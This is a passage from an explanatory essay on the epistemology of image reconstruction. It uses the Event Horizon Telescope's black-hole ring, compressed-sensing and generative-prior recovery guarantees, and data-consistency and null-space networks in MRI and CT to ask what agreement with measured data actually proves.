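Feng and colleagues varied only the prior. They trained one diffusion model on 45,000 small photographs of things such as aeroplanes and dogs, and another on 160,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They trained a third on 100,000 images from detailed simulations of magnetised gas around a black hole, and a fourth on 9,070 images from a simpler model, which predicts plain crescents. They combined each prior with the 2017 data, using "closure" quantities, which combine the readings of three or four telescopes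 so that errors at individual telescopes cancel.

They measured the fit with a version of the chi-squared statistic. This is roughly the average squared residual in units of the noise, so a value near 1 suggests a good fit. The table gives the range of their results over the four days, with sizes in microarcseconds.

| Training images | Ring diameter | Ring width | Brightness of the centre relative to the ring | Chi-squared |
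|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 41.2–42.5 | 12.4–14.1 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.69–1.09 |
| Gas simulations | 41.2–42.4 | 8.9–10.0 | 0.02 | 0.65–1.06 |
| Simple crescents | 40.5–45.0 | 18.5–21.6 | 0.16–0.26 | 1.00–1.50 |
| Faces | 41.7–55.0 | 11.7–17.5 | 0.01–0.21 | 0.65–1.08 |

Every prior produced a ring or something close to one, even the face prior, apparently by fitting an eye to the data. The diameter was stable except for the value of 55.0 ± 15.8, which came from the face prior on the day with the fewest observations. The position of the brightest part and the lopsidedness of the ring were also consistent across priors, within their uncertainties.

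The ring's width and the darkness of its centre depended heavily on the prior. With the crescent prior, the ring was about twice as wide as with the gas-simulation prior, and its centre was about ten times as bright. A faint patch southwest of the ring appeared with three of the priors but not with the crescent prior. Feng and colleagues concluded that this patch depends on the prior, which would have been hard to tell from images made with only one prior.

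Chi-squared was not enough to choose among these differing pictures. The crescent prior fitted slightly worse than the others, which suggests that it is too rigid, but Feng and colleagues regard all the chi-squared values as signs of a good fit. The gas and face priors had nearly identical values but produced very different pictures.

Feng and colleagues also ran tests on simulated data, where they knew the true image. For a pair of blobs, the prior learned from everyday photographs gave reconstructions with an average similarity of 0.94 to the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The prior learned from gas simulations gave 0.49, because it strongly favours a thin ring in the centre. The two chi-squared values were 0.96 and 0.77 with the photograph prior and 1.00 and 0.81 with the gas prior. Across all eight test images, they saw no correlation between fit to the data and similarity to the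 truth.

### Does agreement among methods justify the ring?

The three priors in the toy example returned (2, 4), (0, 5) and (6, 2). These images differ in both pixels but have the same value of a + 2b, which the instrument measured. This suggests a way to tell whether a feature comes from the data or from the prior. If very different priors produce the same feature, it probably comes from the data.

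Doboszewski and Elder defend the ring with this kind of argument, which philosophers call a robustness argument. A conclusion that holds under different auxiliary assumptions is less likely to be wrong because one of them is false. This matters most when nobody can repeat the observation with another instrument, as was the case for M87* at this resolution.

They contrast the ring with the BICEP2 team's claim to have detected gravitational waves from the early universe. That claim depended on one model of the dust in our galaxy. Data from the Planck satellite later showed that the model was wrong and that dust could account for the entire signal.

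Agreement among the methods is not evidence of a ring if they would have produced one from any data. Doboszewski and Elder therefore also require that the methods give different results for different objects. Tests on simulated shapes showed that they do, since the same software returned a disc from data on a disc and two blobs from data on two blobs. In earlier practice rounds, members of the collaboration had recovered a snowman without knowing what to expect. The final blurring and averaging also fit the argument, because they remove details on which the methods disagreed and leave an image whose remaining features are more secure.

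Galina Weinstein objected in 2020 that agreement between several imaging methods proves little if none of them is the right one, and that a fourth method might show no shadow. She drew on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who had argued that rival models are merely different ways of doing the same thing and that at most one can be correct. Doboszewski and Elder reply that an imaging algorithm is more like an instrument than a model. It does not describe the black hole M87*, so it is neither true nor false, and one can test it on known objects as one would a telescope. This seems right for the algorithms, but each also favours some images over others, and those preferences can suit one object and not another.

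More seriously, the methods may share an assumption. Suppose one method uses a prior for the toy image centred on (6, 2) and another uses a prior centred on (7, 2). Given a reading of 10, the methods return (6, 2) and (6.8, 1.6), which are less than 1 apart. If the truth is (0, 5), both are wrong by more than 6. In 2020, Marie Gueguen described a real case in which simulations of dark matter agreed because they all contained the same numerical artefact.

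Doboszewski and Elder consider this unlikely for the ring, because CLEAN and the variational methods have so little in common. The only assumption they find in all three packages concerns the total brightness of a compact central region, at most 100 microarcseconds across. The four learned priors of Feng and colleagues have a similar limitation. All assume a field of view of 128 microarcseconds, and the photographs and faces fade to black towards the edges. Feng and colleagues say that basic properties of natural images may be enough to recover the ring when the field of view is restricted.

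### The dispute over the field of view

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), the best-known critics of the ring, dispute this assumption. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, they reanalysed the public data with a much wider field of view and found no ring. Their image has a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds away, a third feature further west, and a faint jet like the one that other telescopes detect at longer wavelengths.

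Miyoshi and colleagues attribute the ring partly to gaps in the data. A single point of light, seen through this network, appears as a bright peak surrounded by weaker false ones. The first false peak is about one ring diameter from the main peak, and the network has no measurements at the corresponding telescope spacing. They argue that a narrow field of view turns these false peaks into a ring, and they report producing rings from simulated data of a single point.

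Both sides can cite a good fit. In a conference abstract, *EHTC 公開データ再解析によるM87中心部のコアノット構造*, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) report that their image and the ring leave about equally large residuals in the closure phases, but that their image fits the amplitudes far better. A follow-up paper, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), acknowledges that no earlier or independent observation had shown the core and knots, so the case for them depended entirely on this better fit.

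That is weak support, because the closure phases, which are immune to phase errors at individual telescopes, could not distinguish the two images. Amplitudes also depend on each telescope's calibration, and Miyoshi and colleagues calibrated their data by repeatedly adjusting it to fit a provisional image. This can improve the fit of a wrong image as well as a right one.

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data* rejects the new analysis and attributes it to a flawed understanding of the data and methods. According to this reply, rings appear under a broad range of assumptions, including different fields of view, and the data do not constrain a large jet at all. If the claim about the jet is correct, the jet lies in or near the null space, and neither its presence in one image nor its absence from the other is evidence about M87*.

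The tests on simulated discs and blobs also count against the idea that the gaps alone create rings, but they do not fully exclude a combination of gaps and a narrow field as the cause. Other groups have obtained rings from the same data, but the follow-up paper attributes those to the same cause. The collaboration found the shadow again in observations from the following year. This makes a chance error less likely, although a network with similar gaps could repeat a systematic error.

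The same dispute has since arisen over Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A*, propose that its ring, too, is an artefact of the telescope network's response to a point of light. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A* again cites agreement among several algorithms with independent assumptions, and extensive tests on simulated data.

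### One picture or a range of pictures

In *Coloring Black Holes*, Ochigame, Skulberg and van Dongen (2026) accept that the collaboration produced important evidence but think its single image is the wrong place to look for it. They studied the software and recomputed the images for all 37,500 combinations of settings in the eht-imaging survey. They conclude that there were countless plausible ways to render the data and that researchers could not easily choose among them.

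Some of the choices affect the argument from agreement. In the best combination for eht-imaging, the preference for a round blob had 100 times the weight of the other penalties. One defence is that CLEAN also gives a round shape without assuming one, but this uses the agreement between methods to justify an assumption inside one of them. The survey was also coarse. To limit the computation, it tested only weights that differed by factors of ten. The four teams worked "blind" in that they could not see each other's images, but a website gave them scores for how similar the images were. A team could in principle have adjusted its settings until its score rose.

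The collaboration averaged the three final images for social as well as scientific reasons. Ochigame and colleagues cite the historian Peter Galison, a member, who recalled that nobody wanted to be left out of the result.

They are more worried about PRIMO, a machine-learning method that four members of the collaboration used in 2023 to produce a much sharper ring from the same data. PRIMO learned patterns from simulations of black holes and used them to fill gaps in the data. The original methods had used such simulations only as test cases, so an error in the simulations would have done little harm, whereas PRIMO would carry it into the image. Its creators answer that methods that did not learn from simulations had already found a ring. That supports the ring but not the extra sharpness, which comes from the simulations wherever the telescopes recorded nothing.

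Ochigame and colleagues would rather see the whole range of reasonable images published. In their view, the strongest evidence for the ring is that the main features changed little when the collaboration varied its choices. They add that untried or unreported choices might produce more variation.

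## When does agreement with the data guarantee a correct output?

A prior can make agreement with the data guarantee a correct output, but only if it rules out enough images that any two remaining ones would give clearly different measurements.

### From residual to error

Let S be the set of possible objects. Suppose there is a number α, greater than zero, such that for any two objects u and v in S

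‖A(u − v)‖ ≥ α‖u − v‖

In words, the noiseless measurements of two possible objects are at least α times as far apart as the objects themselves. If the true object x and the output x̂ both belong to S, then

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ (‖Ax̂ − y‖ + ‖e‖) / α

so the error is at most the residual plus the noise, divided by α.

The proof starts from the noise, e = y − Ax, which gives A(x̂ − x) = (Ax̂ − y) + e. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts, so ‖A(x̂ − x)‖ is at most the size of the residual plus the size of the noise. By the condition on S, it is also at least α‖x̂ − x‖. Dividing by α gives the result.

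If the residual and the noise are both 0.1, the error is at most 0.2 when α = 1 and at most 20 when α = 0.01, which may be too loose to be useful. The proof does not depend on how the output was produced, so the bound applies equally to the output of a neural network, a traditional method or a guess.

If any image is possible, α for the two-pixel instrument that reads a + 2b and a + 2.1b is the instrument's smallest singular value, about 0.031. Noise of 0.2 moved the exact fit from (6, 2) to (10, 0), an error of 4.5. The bound on the error for that noise is 0.2/0.031 ≈ 6.5.

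With the first reading alone, the instrument has a null space and α is zero. A stronger assumption can make α positive again. Suppose the two pixels are always equal. Any two possible images then differ by some (t, t), which has length √2·t and changes the reading by 3t, so α = 3/√2 ≈ 2.1. If the reading is exactly 10, (3.33, 3.33) is the only possible image that matches it, and the bound on its error is zero. But if the assumption is false and the true image is (6, 2), this output has an error of 3.0 even though its residual is zero.

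Some condition of this kind is necessary because no method can distinguish between possible objects that give identical measurements. Leong and Traonmilin (2025) note in *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors* that identifying objects in a set with few degrees of freedom requires a lower bound on measured distances.

### Sparse objects

The best-known guarantees come from compressed sensing, a theory of sparse objects that Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed in the 2000s.

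Consider an image with three pixels, a, b and c, and an instrument that measures a + c and b + c. The instrument's matrix A has columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If both readings are 3, every image of the form (3 − t, 3 − t, t) fits exactly, including (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Only (0, 0, 3) has a single non-zero pixel, so if the true image is known to have at most one, it must be (0, 0, 3).

This works for every image with one non-zero pixel. Two such images differ in at most two pixels, but every non-zero change in the null space is a multiple of (1, 1, −1) and alters all three. The difference between two distinct images of this kind is therefore never in the null space. Here α is about 0.62, so if the residual and the noise are each 0.1, the error is at most 0.32.

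The true image has to be sparse, not just the output. If the true image is (3, 3, 0), a method that looks for sparse images still returns (0, 0, 3), which fits the data exactly but has an error of 5.2.

For larger problems, mathematicians use two standard conditions on A. The restricted isometry property requires that, after suitable scaling, A changes the squared distance between any two possible objects by at most a fraction δ, with δ less than 1:

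(1 − δ)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖A(u − v)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖u − v‖²

The left half is the earlier condition with α = √(1 − δ). Leong and Traonmilin state that if the entries of A are random Gaussian numbers, on the order of s log(N/s) measurements typically suffice for objects with s non-zero entries out of N. For 100 non-zero entries out of 10,000, this is about 460 times a constant. The total number of pixels, N, affects the result only through the logarithm.

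The other condition is the robust null space property, which Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, use to explain why sparse methods can be stable. For every vector v and every group of at most s entries, it requires

‖v inside the group‖ ≤ (ρ/√s) × (sum of |v| outside the group) + γ‖Av‖

for some fixed γ and some fixed ρ below 1. When v lies in the null space, the last term disappears, so the inequality prevents a few entries from holding most of a hidden change. In the three-pixel example, each entry of (1, 1, −1) has size 1 and the other two add up to 2. The property therefore holds for s = 1 with ρ = ½.

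The resulting theorem applies to a particular method. Among all images whose residual is at most η, the assumed limit on the noise, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Its error is then at most

C₁ × (sum of |x| outside its s largest entries) / √s + C₂ × η

where C₁ and C₂ depend only on ρ and γ. In the example, the sum of absolute values along (3 − t, 3 − t, t) is smallest at t = 3, so the method finds (0, 0, 3). This matters in practice because searching directly for the sparsest image that fits takes impossibly long for large problems, whereas minimising the sum is manageable.

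The first term allows for objects that are only nearly sparse. This makes the theorem much more useful, because photographs and scans seldom have many pixels that are exactly zero. The theorem also covers images that become nearly sparse after a wavelet transform, which describes an image by patterns at different scales and positions, as photographs and scans often do. For the image (3, 3, 0), the first term is large, so the error of 5.2 doesn't contradict the theorem. But calculating that term requires the true image.

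### Images that a generative network can produce

Sparsity describes an image of a face or a knee only crudely. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with the range of a generative network, which is the set of images the network can produce. The network turns a short list of k numbers into an image of n pixels, and the method searches for the list whose image best fits the measurements.

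The condition is almost the same as before. Any two images in the range that differ substantially must give substantially different measurements, with a small allowance for differences too fine to matter. Random Gaussian measurements provably satisfy this condition with high probability. For a common type of network with d layers, this requires on the order of kd log n measurements.

A real image will usually lie somewhat outside the range. Let r be its distance from g, the closest image the network can produce. A random A rarely more than doubles the length of a given vector, so g misses the data by at most 2r + ‖e‖. The search looks for the best fit, so its output should do about as well. Both images lie in the range, so the residual-to-error inequality limits the distance between them, and adding r gives a limit on the distance from the output to the truth. With the constants filled in,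 the theorem is

error ≤ 6r + 3‖e‖ + 2ε

where ε is how far the search fell short of the best possible fit. A small residual proves that ε is small, but it doesn't show that r is.

In Bora and colleagues' experiments, r mattered most. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with k = 20, their method needed 25 measurements to match the accuracy of a standard sparse method with 400. Their method stopped improving after about 100 measurements, and the sparse method became more accurate somewhere beyond 500. On face images of 12,288 values, the same happened after 5,000 measurements.

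To find the cause, they first measured images that the network itself had produced, so that r was zero. Recovery was almost perfect with very few measurements. They then gave the method every pixel of real images and had it search for the closest images the network could produce. The remaining squared error per pixel was 0.005 for digits, compared with 0.009 in the ordinary test with 100 measurements, and 0.020 for faces, compared with 0.028 with 500 measurements. More than half of the error therefore seems to come from the network's inability to produce the real images exactly, assuming the search found the closest matches.

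*Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) warns that reconstruction constrained by a generative model can return plausible but wrong images, because modern generators are so realistic. Both this paper and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treat the generator's range as a limit on what the method can recover. The later text notes that a method confined to the range cannot exactly recover an object that is not close to it.

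Later papers relax several of the original assumptions. *GenMod* (2022) describes an extension that lets the true object differ from the network's images in a few entries. The 2017 theorem does not establish whether a search will find the best fit, and instead includes any shortfall in the bound. *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) addresses this for a search that adds random noise to its steps. *Infinite dimensional generative sensing* (2026) extends the theory to continuous objects, for which the number of measurements needed does not grow with the resolution of the image.

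Diffusion models are harder to fit into this framework because they do not come with an explicit set of possible images. Leong and Traonmilin show that, for some idealised distributions, removing noise with a diffusion model amounts to moving an image towards the nearest point of such a set. Alternating this step with a correction towards the data leads to the true object. The proof requires noiseless data, a true object inside the set and a denoiser whose deviations from the ideal step vanish as the method proceeds. It also requires restricted isometry, and a δ below about 0.62 is enough for sparse objects.

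*Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) does include noise and allows for errors in what the diffusion model has learned, with guarantees that weaken gradually as those errors grow. Its theorem again assumes that the true objects are sparse vectors from a known distribution. The result therefore shows that diffusion methods can work under favourable conditions, but not that a model trained on hospital scans meets those conditions.

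### Certificates from residuals

*No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (Katende, June 2026) proposes using residuals as a routine test of learned outputs. It applies to quantities that obey a differential equation, such as a hidden heat source to be located from temperature readings. The system estimates both the hidden quantity and the physical field that quantity produces, so an output can misfit the measurements or violate the equation or its boundary conditions.

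Katende assumes that, for a stated set of admissible outputs, these three discrepancies control the error. With a limit on the noise, this gives a radius around the output that must contain the truth:

R = C × (data residual + equation residual + boundary residual + noise limit)ᵖ

where p is between 0 and 1. If p = 1 and only the data residual matters, this is the earlier inequality with C = 1/α.

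The procedure also computes a radius for a baseline, such as a traditional reconstruction. If the learned output's radius is no larger than the baseline's, with an optional tolerance, the procedure accepts the learned output. Otherwise, it returns the baseline. If both radii are valid and the tolerance is zero, the error of the final output is at most the baseline's radius. An accepted learned output can still be less accurate than the baseline, since either error may be much smaller than its radius.

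Katende made the "learned" outputs in the tests by altering the true answer by known amounts, not by training networks, so the tests check the acceptance rule but not the behaviour of real systems. The tests also used a different radius from the one in the proof. It included an extra term for unfinished training and, in some tests, gave violations of the equation a weight as low as 0.01.

In one test, which involved finding the source in a simple physical equation, the procedure accepted an accurate output because its radius was 4.930, smaller than the baseline's 5.375. In a CT-like test with 15 directions covering 100 degrees, the procedure rejected an output that was 1.9% off and more accurate than the baseline, because its radius was 7.922 and the baseline's was 6.520. Katende regards this rejection as correct, since nobody knows the true error when the decision has to be made.

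In 21,000 simulated trials of the source problem, the procedure accepted the learned output 1,235 times. The accepted output was more accurate than the baseline in 1,221 of these cases and less accurate in the other 14, so "no harm" does not literally mean that the error never increases. Because of its caution, the procedure also rejected 11,499 outputs that were more accurate than the baseline.

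Another test shows how far a certificate can be from the true error. The task was to work out an object's initial temperatures from readings taken later. Katende compared an accurate output with a "hallucinated" one, which was the same output with a rapid ripple added.

| Time T | Radius, accurate output | Relative error | Radius, with ripple | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1486 | 11% | 0.6688 | 96% |
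| 0.08 | 0.1181 | 7% | 0.1612 | 96% |
| 0.16 | 0.2388 | 13% | 0.2389 | 97% |

Heat flow smooths out rapid ripples first. About half of this ripple remains at T = 0.02, but less than 0.5% remains at T = 0.16. By then the ripple hardly affects the predicted readings, and the two radii are almost identical even though one error is more than seven times the other.

The ripple also makes the guarantee fail. The published figures imply that the hallucinated output was about 1.2 from the truth at T = 0.16, roughly five times its radius. Katende had calculated C for temperatures made up of eight slow waves, which do not include the ripple, so the output was outside the admissible set and the bound did not apply. The procedure still rejected the output because the baseline had a smaller radius, 0.0464.

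### The premises that are hard to check

A method can often ensure that its output belongs to S, for example by searching only among sparse images or only within a network's range. An ordinary trained network has no such restriction, but one can at least examine its output.

It is much harder to establish whether the truth belongs to S. In sparse methods, researchers choose S explicitly and can debate the choice. Gottschling and colleagues point out in *The troublesome kernel* that a learned method has only training images as samples of S, and these may include nothing like a patient's rare injury.

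The measurements can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If the three-pixel instrument reads 3 and 1 without noise, no image with a single non-zero pixel fits, so the assumption that the true image has only one must be wrong. But if the true image is (3, 3, 0), the readings are 3 and 3, and (0, 0, 3) fits them perfectly, so the data can't show that the same assumption is wrong.

A larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but it also tends to have a smaller α. Allowing two non-zero pixels adds (3, 3, 0) to the set, but it also reduces α to zero, because two images in the set can now differ by (3, 3, −3), which lies in the null space. A generative network with more inputs can represent more images, but it also needs more measurements under the theorem of Bora and colleagues.

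Even if S is right, someone still has to find α. Random Gaussian measurements make this easy in theory, but scanners don't take them. Bora and colleagues enlarged small, blurred pictures with the general approach that PULSE later used, and some of the results matched the originals closely. They cautioned that averaging neighbouring pixels may not satisfy their condition, in which case their theorems would not apply.

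Calculating α directly for a given instrument soon becomes impossible. If an image has 10,000 pixels, of which up to 100 can be non-zero, one would have to examine every group of 200 columns of A, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. For a generative network, one could estimate α by producing many pairs of images and finding the pair whose measurements are closest relative to the distance between the images. But the sample may miss a worse pair, in which case the estimate of α is too high and the bound on the error is too low.

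Jin and colleagues estimated a local α from training images near the one they wanted to recover. Higher values tended to go with smaller errors, so the estimate is useful for choosing measurements, but they do not claim that it predicts the error exactly. Their theorem covers only outputs close to the truth, so a high local α doesn't rule out an output that shows a 7 but fits data measured from a 9.

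Katende could calculate the constants because the unknown in each test was a combination of 6 to 36 fixed patterns. The CT-like test therefore had 420 measurements for 36 unknown coefficients, which made it far easier than a real scan with large gaps. In a test modelled on geophysics, the constant depends on the unknown material. Katende calculated it using the material's true values, which are available only in a simulation.

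## What is agreement worth when it is built into the system?

Many reconstruction systems correct each image to fit the measurements before outputting it. This often improves the image, but it also changes what a small residual can show. Some designs force an exact fit, and others only push the image towards one.

### Overwriting what the network predicts

Schlemper, Caballero and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Cascade of Convolutional Neural Networks for Dynamic MR Image Reconstruction*, reconstruct MRI films of the beating heart with a chain of networks. After each network comes a "data consistency layer", which takes the Fourier transform of the network's image to find the k-space values the image implies. At points the scanner skipped, the layer keeps the network's value s. At points the scanner measured, it combines s with the measured value m:

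(s + λm) / (1 + λ)

If the network implies a value of 8 and the scanner recorded 10, the result is 9 with λ = 1 and 9.8 with λ = 9. The measured value replaces the network's value completely only as λ grows without limit. Schlemper and colleagues adjust λ to the noise, because full replacement would copy the noise into the image. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) also describes the layer as taking a weighted average in practice. This average moves the result toward the measured value without forcing the two to match.

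TU Berlin's *Data-Consistency Layers and MoDL* gives an exact version, which moves the network's image to the nearest image that fits the data. For the two-pixel instrument that measures a + 2b and reads 10, this version adds or subtracts a multiple of (1, 2), the direction the instrument measures.

| Network's guess | Predicted reading | Corrected output | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) | 15 | (8, 1) | 0 |
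| (7, 4) | 15 | (6, 2) | 0 |
| (1, 7) | 15 | (0, 5) | 0 |

The measurements determine one part of each output, and the network determines the rest, which lies in the null space. The TU Berlin page is subtitled "Preventing the Network from Hallucinating", and the layer does prevent hallucinations that contradict the data. But at most one of these three outputs can be the real image.

### Alternating a network with the data

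An unrolled network runs a fixed number of rounds of a search, with a learned step in each round, and engineers train all the rounds together. Aggarwal, Mani and Jacob (2017), in *MoDL*, begin each round with a network that removes noise and artefacts from the current image. Call the result z. A data step then finds the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − z‖²

For MRI with a single coil, the solution at each measured point is (m + λs)/(1 + λ), where s is now the value implied by z. Because λ multiplies the network's value, a larger λ loosens the fit to the measurements. (The TU Berlin page states the opposite, which contradicts the formula.) With several coils there is no simple formula, so the system searches for the minimum numerically in every round.

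Training sets λ along with the rest of the network, so the output fits the measurements as closely as was useful for the training images. Unless λ is zero, the output is a compromise between the measurements and the network. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the data steps as encouraging consistency.

*Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data* (Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that updates an image over ten rounds. Each round applies two changes at once, one from learned filters and one that moves the image slightly in the direction that reduces the residual. In the toy example, the second change might take (2, 3) to (2.2, 3.4), which raises the predicted reading from 8 to 9. The filters may lower the reading in the same round.

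The system learns about 131,000 numbers, including the weights on the ten data moves, by comparing its images with references from full scans. The design does not require the final residual to be below the noise, so the system's output can still fail the check.

### Networks confined to the null space

Schwab, Antholzer and Haltmeier (2018), in *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems*, start from a traditional reconstruction and allow a network to change only what the instrument cannot measure. Their design is

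L = Id + (Id − A†A)N

where Id leaves an image as it is and N is any network. A† is the pseudoinverse, which finds the image with the least energy among those that fit the measurements best. For a reading of 10, it gives (2, 4). Applying A†A to an image keeps only its measured part, so Id − A†A keeps only its null-space part.

The proof that L leaves the predicted measurements unchanged takes one line:

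ALx = Ax + (A − AA†A)N(x) = Ax

The bracket is zero because AA†A = A. If we measure an image, reconstruct it with A† and measure the reconstruction, we get the original measurements.

Suppose the starting image is (2, 4) and the network proposes adding (5, 0). The null-space part of this proposal is (4, −2), so the output is (6, 2). If the network instead proposes (−1, 3), the output is (0, 5). Both outputs have a residual of zero. More generally, the output has exactly the same residual as the starting image, whether that residual is small or large.

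Frikel, Göppel and Haltmeier (2023), in *Data-proximal null-space networks for inverse problems*, show that this design can express any method that retouches an image without ever altering its predicted measurements. The condition is that small changes in the method's input cause only proportionally small changes in its output.

They also show that exact agreement protects some visible features. In an idealised limited-angle CT scan, two images with identical data have the same sharp edges in every orientation that the scan covers. A null-space network therefore cannot add or erase such an edge, but exact agreement does not prevent it from adding or erasing edges in other orientations.

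### What convergence means here

Haltmeier and Hwang prove that null-space networks converge, meaning that the output approaches the true object as the noise shrinks to zero, provided the starting reconstruction comes from a traditional method that also converges. But the theorem covers only objects that the network would return from perfect data.

Suppose the network turns (2, 4) into (6, 2) whenever the reading is 10. As the measurements improve, the output approaches (6, 2), whether the true image is (6, 2) or (0, 5), which is a distance of 6.7 from (6, 2).

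The proof relies on a limit, K, on how strongly the network can amplify differences between its inputs. The error of the output is at most K times the error in the measured part of the starting image. Schwab and colleagues had already shown how fast this second error shrinks with the noise δ. For suitable starting methods, it is at most a constant times δ raised to the power 2μ/(2μ + 1), where μ is larger for objects that depend less on weakly measured directions. With μ = ½, reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of 10.

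Haltmeier and Hwang point out that, given exact data, the network produces an output that fits the data whatever its learned weights are, so a network with random weights would also pass a check for agreement with the data. Training determines which objects the theorem covers, and whether a particular patient is among them is a separate question.

If the starting image fits the data, the network can still add hallucinations, but only ones that also fit the data. Haltmeier and Hwang consider these partly unavoidable because any reconstruction method has to fill in what the data do not determine. The method does this using the statistics of some class of images, so a change that removes an artefact in one class may create a hallucination in another.

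They tested this on simulated images, each showing a single square. They trained a null-space network and an unrestricted network on 100 images of striped squares, then tested both on striped squares and on plain grey ones. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of 10 decibels (dB) means the squared error falls to a tenth.

| Method | Striped squares | Plain squares |
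|---|---|---|
| Starting reconstruction | 15.5 dB | 23.7 dB |
| Unrestricted network | 19.2 dB | 19.8 dB |
| Null-space network | 15.9 dB | 27.3 dB |

The unrestricted network was clearly better on the familiar stripes, but it damaged the images of plain squares. On the squares, the null-space network's squared error was less than a fifth of the unrestricted network's. However, the unrestricted network did slightly better on the squares by another measure, structural similarity, and the averages cover only 20 images. Still, the result suggests that built-in agreement can limit the harm a network does to images of unfamiliar objects.

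### Allowing small departures

A null-space network also preserves any noise in the starting reconstruction. Frikel and colleagues relaxed the null-space restriction with data-proximal networks, which may change the predicted measurements by up to a fixed limit β. If a change would exceed that limit, the system shrinks the measured part of the change to fit. The final residual is therefore at most the starting residual plus β. With a starting image of (2, 4) and β = 0.5, the predicted reading must stay between 9.5 and 10.5.

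The budget also lets the network correct weakly measured directions. For an object of limited size, an ideal limited-angle CT scan has no null space. The missing information lies in directions that the scan measures extremely weakly, which a strict null-space network could not correct. But allowing these corrections removes the guarantee about edges, because adding a sharp edge changes the data arbitrarily little if the edge is faint enough.

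In a later revision of the paper, Frikel and colleagues compared the designs on 500 simulated CT scans of randomly placed ellipses. The scans covered 120 degrees and had 5% noise, and β equalled the noise level. The starting images came from a traditional method that penalises energy.

| Method | Average residual, relative to the noise | Average squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Largest change to the predicted data, relative to the noise |
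|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reconstruction | 0.75 | 12.1 | none |
| Null-space network | 0.75 | 7.6 | practically 0 |
| Data-proximal network | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted network | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.13 |

The null-space network had a smaller residual than the data-proximal network but about 20 times its squared error, so ranking the networks by residual would have selected the worst one. The null-space network's starting images had a residual below the noise level, so they had reproduced some of the noise, which the network could not remove.

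A different starting method produced images that missed the data by 2.2 times the noise on average. With this method, the unrestricted network sometimes changed the data by more than nine times the noise. The data-proximal network stayed within its budget but was less accurate, with an error of 1.75 against 1.44 in the same units. All the test objects resembled the training objects, so the experiment doesn't show how much the budget helps with unfamiliar objects, where it should be most useful.

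### Diffusion models guided by the data

A diffusion model removes noise in small steps, and engineers can use the measurements at each step. One way is to make a small adjustment that reduces the residual, which encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee it.

Another way is to split the model's current estimate into its measured and null-space parts and replace the measured part with A†y. *NPN* (2025), a paper on learning null-space information, lists several diffusion methods that use this split, along with unrolled networks and other designs. If some image fits the measurements exactly and the replacement is the last step, the output has zero residual.

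Each random start can then produce a different image that fits the data perfectly, much like the 1,000 corrected knee images that Edupuganti and colleagues sampled for each scan.

*SONAR* (2026), a paper on CT from few viewing angles, criticises methods based on this split for mainly enforcing consistency and doing little to control the structure of the null-space part. When measurements are very sparse or the objects differ from the training images, the learned prior can add structures that the data do not support or that make no anatomical sense.

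### A pass that could not have failed

Bayes's rule shows how much a passed check should change one's confidence. In terms of odds, it reads

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if correct) / P(pass if wrong)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a system forces every output to fit the data, correct and wrong outputs both pass with probability one. The ratio is then one, so passing does not change the odds that an output is correct.

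The measurement still has value. In the earlier example, five of the 100 equally likely whole-number images fit the reading of 10. Suppose one system ignores the reading and guesses an image at random. A correct guess always passes the check, but only 4 of the 99 wrong images do, so the likelihood ratio is about 25. A pass raises the chance that the guess is correct from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5.

Another system picks at random from the five images that fit the reading. Its chance of being correct is 1 in 5 both before and after the check. Both systems end up equally reliable because the reading contributes once in each case. It tests the first system's guess, and it helps produce the second system's output. Treating the second system's pass as further support would count the same reading twice.

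Real networks do not guess at random, so an unforced pass can be worth much more or much less than this. If a network's mistakes lie almost entirely in the null space, wrong outputs pass nearly as often as correct ones, and the ratio is close to one even though nobody forced the fit. But an unfamiliar object may cause errors in the measured part as well, and a large residual would then be a useful warning about the whole image.

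A data-consistency layer removes the warning that a mismatch with the data would give. It corrects the error in the measured part of the image but leaves the error in the null space, which no residual can reveal. Engineers could preserve some of the information by recording how much the network's image disagreed with the data before the correction. But a network that received the measurements as input may have learned to reproduce them without getting the rest of the image right, which is a reason to test it on measurements it never received.

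Forced agreement can also hide a fault in the forward model. Suppose the model assumes that the instrument measures a + 2b, but it actually measures a + 3b. If the true image is (4, 2), the reading is 10. When a network without a correction step returns the true image, the assumed rule predicts 8, and the mismatch shows that something is wrong. A consistency layer would instead move the image to (4.4, 2.8), which is wrong but passes the check, so nobody would have a reason to inspect the instrument.

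Even a system designed to fit the data can fail to do so. Hammernik and colleagues scanned knees with 15 coils. Sampling a quarter of k-space with that many coils would still give nearly four readings per pixel, and in general no image fits all of them exactly. If the patient had moved, for example, a large residual would remain. A small residual is therefore some evidence for the forward model, but little evidence about what the network added in weakly measured directions.

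### Prediction, accommodation and severe tests

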